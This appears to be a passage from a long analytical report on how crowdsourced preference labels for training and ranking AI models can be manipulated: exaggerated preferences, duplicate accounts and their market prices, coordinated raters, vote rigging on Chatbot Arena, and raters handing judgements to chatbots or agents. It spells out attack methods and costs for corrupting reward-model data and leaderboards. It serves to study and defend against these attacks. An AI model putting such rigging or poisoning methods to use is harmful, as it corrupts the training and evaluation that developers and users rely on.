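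Raters only pick answers, so they can't directly claim a strong preference. But the Bradley-Terry formula estimates strength from consistency, so they can exaggerate a preference just by picking the same kind of answer every time. If a rater picks safer answers 69 percent of the time, the formula estimates a gap of 0.8 between their score and that of the alternatives. If the same rater picks them 98 percent of the time, the estimated gap is 3.9, almost five times as large.

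Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one liar can, in the worst case, destroy nearly all of the value when a method estimates each rater's weights separately and adds up the values. Suppose four raters want sound advice, but each cares about it only a quarter as strongly as the method allows. A fifth wants the chatbot to mention a particular driving school. One bad answer mentions the school briefly and is also extremely long. Nobody cares about length, but the fifth rater pretends to care about it as strongly as possible, which slightly outweighs the other four combined. The developer then picks the bad answer, so the fifth rater gains very little and the others lose almost everything. The example is contrived, since it needs a feature that nobody cares about and that the bad answer has in abundance, but reward models are known to pick up on length.

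### The price of a fully strategyproof rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof rule, meaning one that nobody can ever gain from manipulating, can do very badly. Their proof relies on a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. Under that theorem, a strategyproof voting rule with three or more possible winners must always choose the same voter's favorite. Rules that involve chance are slightly less restricted, since they can pick the voter at random or choose between two options fixed in advance. Majority vote on a single pair is strategyproof only because it has two possible winners.

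Imagine five raters who each have a favourite answer that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others. A compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. A rule that obeys one rater, whether fixed or random, produces an average value of 0.2, while the compromise would produce 0.99. In general, the worst-case value under a strategyproof rule is at most

1/k of the best possible value

The guarantee is 20 percent with five raters and 1 percent with 100. Adding raters makes it worse because the rule still uses only one rater's input. These are worst cases, and a crowd that mostly agrees would lose much less.

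### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a rule under which a rater can gain only a little by lying. The developer estimates each rater's weights, with a margin of error, from that rater's own labels. For each feature, the developer takes the median of the raters' weights instead of the average. The developer then trains the model that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

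The median limits the effect of exaggeration because it depends on which side of the middle a rater is on, not on how far away. Suppose five raters put weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 on safety. The average is 0.46 and the median is 0.4. If the last rater reports 9 instead of 0.9, the average rises to 2.08 and the median stays at 0.4. This rater can move the median only by reporting a weight below 0.4, which lowers it, further from the rater's true weight.

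When the model's behaviour has several features, this works only if the developer can adjust each one without affecting the others. The father's case breaks that assumption, because taking away the keys makes him safer and less independent at once. A rater might then misreport one weight to get more of another feature. The assumption also makes the trained model rather crude, because training pushes every feature as far as it will go in whichever direction the median rater prefers.

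Where the assumption holds, and leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour, the guarantees are

gain from lying: at most a constant × √(d/n)

loss of average value: at most a constant × √(d/k) + a constant × k × √(d/n)

Here n is the number of labels per rater, so people who each judge many comparisons have less to gain from lying, which is a problem for an open crowd. The developer could buy 50,000 judgements from 1,250 raters who do one batch of 40 each, or from 50 raters who do 1,000 each. With the larger crowd, the upper limit on the first part of the loss is five times smaller, but the limit on the second is 125 times larger. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test the rule on people. They also assume that the raters represent the population and that each is a different person. The second assumption matters because anyone who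 controls three of the five accounts chooses the median.

### Charging raters for their influence

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism is a standard way in economics to get people to be honest about how strongly they feel. Everyone reports what each outcome is worth to them in money, the outcome with the highest total wins, and each person pays for the loss their presence causes the others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to use such charges when several parties want to influence how a developer trains one model.

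Suppose three raters would each pay 10 cents for the chatbot to give answer A, and two would each pay 12 cents for answer B. A wins by 30 cents to 24. If any one of A's supporters had been absent, B would have won by 24 to 20, so each of the three pays the 4-cent difference. If one of B's supporters instead claimed 20 cents, B would win by 32 to 30. The other four raters would lose 30 cents' worth of A and get 12 cents' worth of B, so the liar would have to pay the 18-cent difference. B is worth only 12 cents to the liar, who would therefore have done better to be honest.

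Most people can't put a price on a chatbot's advice. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate people's valuations from pairwise comparisons instead. The most that someone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons they judge. The guarantee requires more than d(d + 1)/2 comparisons per person, where d is the number of features. For ten features that means more than 55, which is more than one batch. The method was tested in a simulated electricity market, where people could plausibly put a price on running a washing machine at a different hour, but it is less clear what price a rater should put on a stranger's independence.

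VCG fits a paid anonymous crowd badly. The 18-cent charge is more than a rater earns from three judgements, and a rater who has already received bitcoin can abandon the wallet, so the payer would need to hold a deposit or delay payment. Money also measures strength of feeling poorly when some raters depend on 5-cent judgements and others are wealthy campaigners. And the charges disappear if people exaggerate together, or if one person does so from two wallets. For example, if both of B's supporters claim 40 cents, B wins by 80 to 30 and would still have won if either had been absent, so neither pays.

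### Giving influence to raters who turn out to be right

Hao and Duan use influence as the reward instead of money, partly because settling a payment for every query is costly when the raters are phone users. Raters report how likely they think it is that one answer is right. Once the truth is known, the platform updates each rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

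The constant α controls how fast the weights change. Squared error, like the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts most, whereas cruder rules can reward exaggeration. Hao and Duan describe a rule that gives a weight of 1 for a forecast within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, a rater who believes an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right expects a weight of 0.3 for forecasting 60 percent and 0.6 for forecasting 80 percent.

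Hao and Duan prove that over time the combined forecast becomes nearly as accurate as the best single rater's. But their raters answer questions such as whether a road was congested at 5:20 pm, and sensors in the road later show who was right. Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowd tasks have no such check. If the developer uses the majority's answer as the truth instead, raters again gain influence by siding with the majority.

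A smaller problem is that pseudonymous raters who have lost influence can regain it by opening new accounts. Because weights only fall, the platform must start new accounts at a lower weight than established ones to prevent this.

### Agreement between opposed camps

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, has been tested the most by people who want to steer the result. Unpaid, pseudonymous volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system combines these ratings by bridging, which means that it favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, rather than notes with the most votes.

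Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain how this works. The method, matrix factorisation, predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system estimates each rater's viewpoint from the ratings alone. It finds the numbers that fit all the ratings best, with a penalty on large values. Two raters who like the same notes get similar viewpoints. In practice the viewpoint is a single number that mostly matches political orientation. X normally shows a note to the public only if its helpfulness term is above 0.40.

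If a note pleases only one camp, the viewpoint term explains its ratings and leaves little for helpfulness. In a simple example, raters sit on a scale from −1 to 1, with one camp at −0.5 and the other at 0.5, and a straight line is fitted to their ratings of each note. The note's helpfulness is the line's height at the middle of the scale, minus a baseline for the average and the raters' leniency. Assume a baseline of 0.3 and no penalty. If 90 raters from one camp all find a note helpful and ten from the other all find it unhelpful, the note has 90 percent approval. But its line runs from 1 at the first camp to 0 at the second and crosses the middle at 0.5, so its helpfulness is only 0.2. A note that 80 percent of each camp likes has a flat line at 0.8 and a helpfulness of 0.5, so it appears, while the first note doesn't despite its higher approval.

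Few notes meet this standard. By January 2025, about 60 percent of all ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9 percent of the 1.85 million notes had helpful status, while 88 percent were still waiting for more ratings. The notes that meet it seem to be good. In surveys during the early trial, people with a wide range of political views found the selected notes helpful. Selvam and colleagues also cite studies in which notes slowed the spread of misleading posts and increased trust in fact-checking.

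Bridging is harder to cheat than a majority vote, because supporters from one camp aren't enough. But the system infers a rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, so a group can build rating histories that make its accounts look like political opponents, then use them all to support the same note. Selvam and colleagues simulated this attack with X's public data. Among notes with below-average scores, they could push up to 10.7 percent over the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings, but they couldn't do it to any note that the system had already classed as unhelpful. They estimated the cost at about $30.50 per note, including 50 cents for the votes and $30 for ten phone plans, since each account needs a verified number.

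The simulation covered only the core formula. X also looks for accounts that often vote together, and a note that becomes visible attracts new ratings that may cause it to be hidden again. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, and X has since added a defence based on their results. X recalculates a note's score using only the ratings it requested, and holds the note back if this score differs too much from the original. If the system asked a random 1 percent of raters, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. A developer who assigns comparisons at random already has this protection.

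X made a different choice in September 2022, when it began to tie volunteers' right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between shared viewpoint and a favourable rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Among raters in the smaller camp, the share of ratings given to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. X relaxed its definition of helpfulness at about the same time, so the new policy may not explain all of these changes. But long-standing raters shifted more than newcomers did, which suggests that people changed their behaviour. No money was involved, and the chance to write notes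 seems to have been enough to make some people conform.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are given their viewpoint, instead of by how often they agree with the outcome. Unlike Dawid-Skene weighting, this lets a consistent minority keep its influence. In tests on later Community Notes data, the method reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28 percent and the average error by 6 percent. However, someone who always votes the party line is also very predictable and would gain influence.

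The developer could use bridging to look for answers about the father's driving that both camps of raters accept. An answer that suggests asking the doctor might do well, even if few people rank it first. But bridging needs a long rating history to place each rater, and views on family duty may not follow the political divide that Community Notes relies on. X can also leave a post without a note when the camps disagree, as it usually does, while a chatbot still has to give the daughter an answer.

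## Duplicate accounts and coordinated groups

The rules for comparing raters and combining their labels assume that each account belongs to a different person. In an open crowd, one person may run many accounts that pass for different people, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Different people may also coordinate their labels. In both cases, the developer in the running example pays for five independent opinions on a pair of answers and gets fewer.

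### Why testing the accounts is not enough

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed that members of a network can learn little about one another without a central authority. He was writing about computers that know each other only through messages, but his argument also applies to raters and wallets. One way to check that two accounts are separate is to set a task that nobody could do alone. Even then, someone with ρ (rho) times the resources of the weakest member can pass for ρ members. For raters, the scarce resource is time. A careful rater needs 60 seconds for a comparison and a random clicker needs 3, so even if every account had to work at the same time, a clicker could run 20 of them.

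Duplicate accounts are a worse problem because crowd raters don't all work at the same time. One person can use any number of accounts, one after another.

Members could instead vouch for newcomers. But if a newcomer needs only 50 members to vouch for them, 50 dishonest members can admit as many invented people as they like. Even one dishonest newcomer with no special resources can gain several identities if the honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the newcomer can show a different identity to each group of 50 and gain 20 identities. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under conditions that no large network can meet, such as everyone having nearly equal resources and being tested at the same time.

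People run extra accounts to earn more money or to have more say in the result, and whether an attack is worth the trouble depends on which they want.

### Extra accounts as income

An extra account is profitable if

pay received before the payer bans the account > price of the account + cost of the time spent on it

The cheapest accounts need only a phone number that can receive one text message. Some businesses keep large stocks of SIM cards and sell text-message confirmations one at a time. The University of Cambridge publishes an index of their prices for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, a confirmation cost 26 cents on average with a US number, 10 cents with a British one and $4.93 with a Japanese one. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives averages by platform from the same index, including 8 cents for Facebook and 12 cents for Amazon.

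Accounts that have passed an identity check cost more. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts for Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI. One seller asked $25 for an Indian account. Another asked $70 for one that he said paid $35 an hour, including a residential proxy, a service that makes a connection seem to come from a home in another country. At the running example's rate of 5 cents a judgement, these prices would take the following amounts of work to earn back:

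| What the buyer gets | Price | Judgements needed to earn it back |
|---|---|---|
| Phone confirmation, British number | $0.10 | 2 |
| Phone confirmation, US number | $0.26 | 6 |
| Phone confirmation, Japanese number | $4.93 | 99 |
| Indian Outlier account | $25 | 500 |
| Outlier account said to pay $35 an hour | $70 | 1,400 |

Suppose the developer limits each account to one batch of 40 comparisons and checks only phone numbers. Someone who clicks at random earns $2.00 in base pay per account, plus 16 cents on average from lucky bonuses, and pays 26 cents to confirm the phone number. With 50 accounts, they clear about $95 for 100 minutes of clicking plus sign-up time. Requiring Japanese numbers would turn this into a loss, but then nearly all of the raters would be in Japan.

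The asking prices for verified accounts probably understate what buyers pay, because many sellers are scammers. The reporters paid the $70, then another $30 for a "fraud extension". The seller then demanded $50 more and never handed over the account.

Renting avoids the upfront cost. The owner of an account in a rich country lets someone in a poorer one do the work, and they split the pay. When the reporters advertised for people to work on an account for 40 percent of its earnings, six Kenyans replied. One called the offer "not bad" but said a Canadian owner already gave him 50 percent. Renting appeals to workers because Outlier pays according to local wages, so half of a Canadian rate can be better than a full Kenyan one.

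Someone who rents an account may do careful work, and on factual tasks the payer might lose nothing. But with value labels, if a Kenyan rents a Canadian's account, the payer records the Kenyan's opinion on a father's independence as a Canadian's. AlgorithmWatch also describes the reverse of a Sybil attack, in which family members take turns on one account. The account's labels may then mix several people's views, and a payer who checks for consistency by showing the same comparison twice would mistake their differences for carelessness.

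The size of this trade is hard to determine. One seller told the reporters that he set up ten accounts a day, and a man who ran a team of raters said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider pointed them out.

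### Extra accounts as votes

Now take the rater from the last section whose brother was killed by an elderly driver, and suppose that this person controls a share s of the accounts. The developer picks five accounts at random for each pair. The chance that at least three of the five belong to the attacker is

10 × s³ × (1 − s)² + 5 × s⁴ × (1 − s) + s⁵

If five accounts label each pair and an attacker controls 20 percent of all accounts, the chances that exactly three, four or five of the labels come from the attacker are 5.1, 0.6 and 0.03 percent. The attacker therefore has a majority on about 6 percent of pairs. With 40 percent of the accounts, the attacker has a majority on about 32 percent of pairs.

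The attacker rarely needs a majority, though, because some honest raters vote the same way. In the father's case, 20 percent of honest raters already prefer B, taking away the keys:

| Attacker's share of accounts | Attacker holds at least three of five | B wins the vote | Score gap between A and B if the developer pools all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 6% | 25% | 0.58 |
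| 40% | 32% | 54% | −0.08 |

On a question that divides honest raters evenly, an attacker with 20 percent of the accounts would win 68 percent of the time.

Random assignment spreads the attacker's votes over all 10,000 pairs, most of which have nothing to do with elderly drivers. If raters can choose their own tasks, the attacker can concentrate those votes on chosen pairs. A fifth of the 50,000 judgements is 10,000, enough for a majority of three on each of 3,333 pairs, compared with about 580 pairs under random assignment. An attacker who cares only about 100 pairs on ageing parents needs 300 judgements, which eight accounts can supply at 40 each. Those accounts cost about $2 with US phone numbers. Under random assignment, with 1,250 accounts doing one batch each, the attacker would need about 470 accounts to give B an even chance of winning each pair like the father's.

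That many accounts would cost about $122, but the developer would pay them $940 in base pay. In an unpaid system such as Community Notes, attackers pay for their accounts themselves. Here the developer's payments cover that cost several times over, so a high price for accounts is less of a deterrent to someone who wants influence than to someone who only wants the money.

### When real people coordinate

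People who rate for a living have good reasons to talk to each other, such as warning about payers who reject work unfairly, but they can also share answers. AlgorithmWatch found groups that traded accounts and training, including one with about 1,000 members, but did not report any that shared opinions on value questions.

Whether raters gain from sharing answers depends on the payment rule. With flat pay and no test, copying from a shared list saves no more time than clicking at random. With golden questions, raters gain by pooling what they know about which questions are tests. Paying raters for agreeing with each other gives them the most reason to coordinate, because any shared list earns the payment if enough of them follow it, even if the answers are wrong.

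The multi-task rule, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, doesn't prevent this. Suppose a tenth of the raters follow a shared list that has nothing to do with the content of the answers. When the payer compares two of them, they score 0.5, just like raters who all pick the longer answer. They score 0 on average against anyone else, so their overall average is 0.05, or 0.8 cents a judgement at 16 cents a point. Honest raters still score 0.3 with one another but 0 with the list's followers, for an average of 0.27. That earns them 4.3 cents a judgement, but careful reading takes time worth 4.75 cents. The small group therefore does better than the honest majority after accounting for reading time. If its members can also choose tasks so that the payer mostly compares them with one another, they earn up to 8 cents a judgement.

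Under these numbers, no member of a group that agrees to cheat gains by leaving, because a member who starts reading carefully earns less once the time is counted. This removes a common reason such agreements fail. Cheating is even easier for one person with many accounts, who doesn't have to trust anyone.

### Phone numbers and identity documents

A payer who wants one account per person usually starts by asking for a phone number. This is little burden for most honest people, who already have one, but it links a rater's opinions to something that identifies them. The Cambridge prices also show that it is a weak barrier in many countries. Prices are high in Japan and Australia partly because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification.

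Checking identity documents does more to prevent duplicate accounts. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate the problem completely, and that the authority must ensure each person gets exactly one identity. Outlier asks for a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. The reporters tested how people get around this by posing as a Spaniard named Bartolome. A man with a Kenyan phone number asked for Bartolome's details and began to open an account through a Spanish proxy. Outlier then texted Bartolome and asked him to upload his photo identification, and the reporters stopped there.

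Indicator's *ID-Verified Hot Chicks* describes companies that rent people's verified LinkedIn profiles for mass advertising. A better check for forgeries would not help, because the identity document is real and its owner cooperates. Outlier told the reporters that it also watches how accounts behave and deactivates suspicious ones. Raters in Europe said Outlier had become stricter.

Identity checks also remove the appeal of an anonymous crowd. Someone without papers, or whose government punishes certain opinions, may be unwilling or unable to give a labelling company a passport scan for 5 cents a judgement. A database that links names to views on religion, sex and family duty is dangerous if it leaks.

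### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is meant to show that an account belongs to a person who has no other account, without revealing who that person is. The best-known version is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. People look into a sphere called an Orb, which photographs their irises. Software turns the pictures into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone who has already signed up. If the code is new, the person's phone receives a credential. The phone can later prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one, and because each website sees a different identifier, two sites can't easily link their records. A developer could use this to allow one account per person while knowing nothing else about the raters.

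Critics object mainly to the scanning. People can't change their irises if the codes leak, and the project offered its own cryptocurrency to those who signed up, which raises doubts about how freely poor people consented. In 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt to the scans, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning there after finding the collection of face and iris images excessive. People also have to get to an Orb, which excludes many phone owners who live far from a large city.

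Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, pointed out in 2023 that people could sell or rent out such credentials. In the running example, a credential holder could lend it to the attacker for one batch and take $1.00, half of the base pay. A careful rater earning $3 an hour works 20 minutes for that amount. Requiring credentials still makes the attack harder, because the attacker would need 470 willing people instead of 470 text messages, and any of those people might reveal the scheme.

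### Making newcomers wait for their money

A payer can also make new accounts less useful without checking identities. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study people who can misbehave and then return under a new name. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have built a reputation. Honest newcomers must accept it too, because at first nobody can tell them from returning cheats. An entry fee would let others trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out people who expect to earn little. The deposits that token platforms require have the same drawback.

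The developer could charge raters dues by delaying their pay. Suppose it bans any account that gets two or more of the four golden questions in a batch wrong. Someone who clicks at random has a 31 percent chance of passing a batch. If the developer pays for each batch as it comes in, including the one that triggers a ban, the random clicker collects $2.91 per account on average, far more than a phone confirmation costs. If the developer instead holds back the money until an account has passed five batches in a row, the clicker has a 0.3 percent chance of collecting $10, or 3 cents per account on average, which is too little to make opening new accounts profitable.

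Careful raters who get each golden question right 95 percent of the time fail only 1.4 percent of batches. But over five batches, nearly 7 percent of them would fail at least one, and some would lose more than three hours' work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* already describes a similar loss, by a rater who compared AI answers. By the rater's account, a payment of about $5 had not arrived after a week. The rater kept working until the balance reached $20 to $30, then received an email about a suspension for a breach of policy, but no proper explanation and no money.

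Delaying pay also gives up the benefits of instant bitcoin payments, including the protection they give raters with unwelcome opinions. It does little against people who want influence, since they can read carefully, answer the golden questions correctly and misreport only on the father and his keys. A good reputation may even make their votes count for more. People can also buy reputations. *How much does a TikTok account cost?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that members of one WhatsApp group offered more than 2,000 second-hand TikTok accounts within five months, at prices from 95 cents to $235.

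### Random assignment and suspicious similarity

Assigning tasks at random doesn't reduce raters' privacy, and it raises the number of accounts an attacker needs from eight to hundreds. It works only if skips are limited, because otherwise the attacker can skip every task until a question about elderly drivers comes up. But a rater who has just lost a parent may have a good reason to skip those questions. The developer could allow a few skips per batch and review accounts that use all of them.

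The payer can also look for accounts whose answers are too similar. Two accounts that copy from one list would agree on all of 40 shared comparisons, while two honest raters who match 80 percent of the time would do so only about once in 7,500 tries.

Two accounts can give identical answers without any copying. A crowd of 1,250 accounts contains about 780,000 pairs, so if every account rated the same 40 comparisons, about 100 honest pairs would match perfectly by chance. If the developer instead assigns each account 40 of 10,000 comparisons at random, two accounts share only 0.16 comparisons on average, too few to reveal copying. The developer could hire 50 raters for 1,000 judgements each. Any two would then share about 100 comparisons, and copying would be easy to detect, but this arrangement suits a small, stable group of raters better than an open crowd.

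Close agreement can also have innocent causes. Two members of a close-knit religious community who agree 95 percent of the time would match on all 40 comparisons 13 percent of the time, nearly a thousand times as often as two typical raters. A payer who bans accounts for being too similar would be far more likely to ban these two than a typical pair, and would lose a minority view that random selection had already made rare. Checking for accounts that share an internet connection can similarly flag families and internet café customers.

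### Votes on Chatbot Arena

The closest existing case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that ranks language models by the votes of pseudonymous visitors. It opened in May 2023, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It fits the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes and ranks the models by the resulting scores. Visitors get free use of the models but no money, so extra accounts bring no income. Influence over the ranking is still valuable, because a high rank is good advertising and people bet on the results. Trading on the November 2026 contest came to about $1.95 million, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model*.

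To help a particular model, an attacker has to recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and several universities, found that a simple program that counts words could pick out a chosen model's answers with over 95 percent accuracy for most of the models tested, given suitable requests. The researchers then simulated an attacker who votes for the model whenever it appears and otherwise abstains, using records of about 1.7 million real votes:

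| Change in rank | Votes needed | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs many more requests than votes because the site chooses models at random and the target model rarely appears. Low-ranked models are easier to move in the rankings because they have fewer votes.

The researchers add up the cost of an attack as

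(number of accounts × price per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of the recognition program

The program would cost an estimated $440, nearly the attacker's whole cost if the site had no defences. If the site required a phone number and allowed 100 requests per account, moving a model from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts, which would add only about $540 at 26 cents each. If the site also refused to count repeated requests, the attacker would have to prepare the program for each new request at about $2.20, and the 206,000 requests would cost more than $450,000. But this would hardly affect a company promoting its own model, because it can recognise the model's answers by logging them or marking them invisibly.

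*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient attack. In a Bradley-Terry fit, every vote affects every score to some degree, so an attacker can lift one model by voting against the model ranked just above it, whichever opponent that higher-ranked model faces. In simulations with 20,000 rigged votes, the attacker's model rose about four places when the attacker voted only in matchups that included it, and about ten when the attacker voted in every matchup. With the second method, the model still rose about five places when it never appeared. Two raters in the last section exploited the same weakness in a reward model when they made B win by lying only about A and C.

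Careless voters also distort the ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10 percent of the votes in a smaller set of 55,000 with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places and another fell five. When the replacement votes all went to a model ranked 36th, it rose to 29th.

Bad votes are hard to identify after they are cast. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions on points such as reasoning and style. The students were committed to careful work and had no time limit, but their agreement never rose above 27 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). A site that removed voters for disagreeing with others would also remove careful voters like these.

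A site can instead look for accounts whose whole voting pattern is unusual. The Google-led group showed that this catches attackers who vote at random when their model isn't in the comparison, but not those who follow the published ranking on those votes. The site could publish a slightly altered ranking as a trap, but this would also mislead everyone else. Min and colleagues found that if one of their attackers cast about 20 percent of its votes normally, the detection rate dropped to 20 percent, while the attacker lost less than 15 percent of its gain. They also tried discarding any vote for a model with less than a 30 percent chance of winning based on past results, but attackers still gained six places or more. On value labels, this filter would delete every honest vote for B in the father's case, since only 20 percent of raters prefer it.

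Some differences between the paid crowd and Arena help attackers, and others help the developer. An attacker in the paid crowd can recognise an answer that tells the daughter to take away the keys by reading it, without needing a program. But the developer writes the requests and decides who sees which pair, while Arena's visitors write their own requests and can abstain as often as they like.

Arena already had bot detection, limits on voting and checks for unusual voters when the researchers reported the problem in August 2024. These did not stop Zhao and colleagues, who sent 100 automated requests through the site that October and got a vote accepted. They cast only ties to avoid affecting the ranking. Arena then worked with the Google-led group on further defences, including logins, which make accounts more expensive to obtain but may change who votes and how. Arena said at the time that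 it knew of no attempt to rig the ranking. An anonymous forum user claimed to have rigged it with a script and won thousands of dollars in bets on the result, but Arena disputed that such an attack would get past its protections.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that Arena told companies when testing of their models began and under which aliases, which could also help anyone at those companies who wanted to rig the votes. Arena also shows new models more often so that they collect votes quickly. In the October test, a fifth of the answers came from two models that were released two days later.

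Arena's policy of April 2026 still allows companies to test unreleased models under an alias, but it marks those scores as preliminary until the public version has collected enough fresh votes. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to be ranked, though most get more. If a new model wins half of its first 1,000 comparisons, adding 100 rigged wins would raise its share of wins to 54.5 percent.

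## Raters who hand the task to a language model

Even if the developer confirms that its 1,250 accounts belong to 1,250 different people, any of them can still show the two answers to a chatbot and click on the one it picks. If that takes 15 seconds instead of 60, a rater who gets 5 cents a judgement makes $12 an hour instead of $3.

The tests that catch random clickers are of little use here, because the chatbot reads both answers. It will get nearly all the golden questions right, especially if the developer chose comparisons that a reward model judged with high confidence. If it makes the same choice 95 percent of the time when shown a comparison twice, it will look just as consistent as the careful rater in the earlier example, even though the labels aren't the rater's own.

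They also distort the data differently. Random clicks pull a vote towards an even split, while a chatbot's choices pull it towards whichever answer the chatbot prefers. In the case of the father and his car keys, 80 percent of careful raters choose answer A, the talk and the driving assessment. Suppose 60 percent of the crowd reads carefully, and that the chatbot gives its preferred answer 97 percent of the time:

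| What the other 40 percent do | A's share of the votes | Score gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Read carefully too | 80% | 1.39 |
| Click at random | 68% | 0.75 |
| Use a chatbot that prefers A | 87% | 1.88 |
| Use a chatbot that prefers B | 49% | −0.03 |

In the last row, the developer sees an evenly divided public, although four out of five people who thought about the question agree.

### Help with wording, delegation and agents

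Some of the ways raters use language models don't spoil the data. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, distinguish people who get help with part of a task, such as translation or wording, from people who hand over all of it. A pairwise comparison has no wording to polish, but a rater with limited English might have a chatbot translate the two answers about the father and then choose between them, and the label would still be the rater's own. A rater who asks the chatbot which answer is better has delegated the judgement, even if they enter the choice themselves.

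A rater can also give a link to an agent, a program in which a language model operates a web browser, and have it fill in the whole task. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reply to Westwood* that this still takes a person with an account. An agent that joins a platform by itself, builds up a credible history and takes one job after another is much harder to run, and they argue that the research they criticise never tested whether such an agent could go unnoticed. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have some interest in the answer.

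### How common it is

An early study on Mechanical Turk, in 2023, found that 33 to 46 percent of raters used a language model to summarise texts. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, repeated the exercise on Prolific a few weeks after that study. They asked 161 people to summarise scientific abstracts and ran the results through a classifier trained on summaries by people and by models. The estimated share of model-written summaries was 33 to 35 percent. This is probably higher than the share for crowd work in general, because abstracts are hard for a person to summarise but trivial for a chatbot, and nobody had told the participants not to use one.

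In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They counted how many seemed to have used a language model for at least one written answer. The main signs were copying the survey's text and pasting in text from elsewhere, pasting something into every open question, or admitting to using a model. In the basic version of the survey, 8 percent of 50 people on Prolific seemed to have used one, compared with 84 percent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

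Two later studies looked mainly for agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an April 2026 preprint that Prolific funded. Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16 percent of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (October 2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues first tried 12 tests on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. They kept the five that people rarely failed and agents often failed. Of the people they watched, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five, while the failure rate online ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk.

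| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two studies from 2023 | Model-written summaries | 33–35% | 33–46% |
| Xu and Malkin, summer 2025 | Any written answer with a model's help | 8% | 84% |
| Prolific-funded preprint, April 2026 | Signs of an agent or bot | Under 1% (12 companies together) | 16% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026 | Failing any of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |

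The figures conflict less than they seem to. A person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph counts in the 2025 survey but may not look like an agent, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues say their tests may miss people who only get help with their answers. Their 6 percent failure rate for Prolific is also not clearly different from the 2.4 percent rate in person. Every study that compared Prolific with Mechanical Turk after 2023 found far more trouble on Mechanical Turk, but it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. A developer hiring now would do better to look at the other five platforms in the October study, where 9 to 20 percent of people failed.

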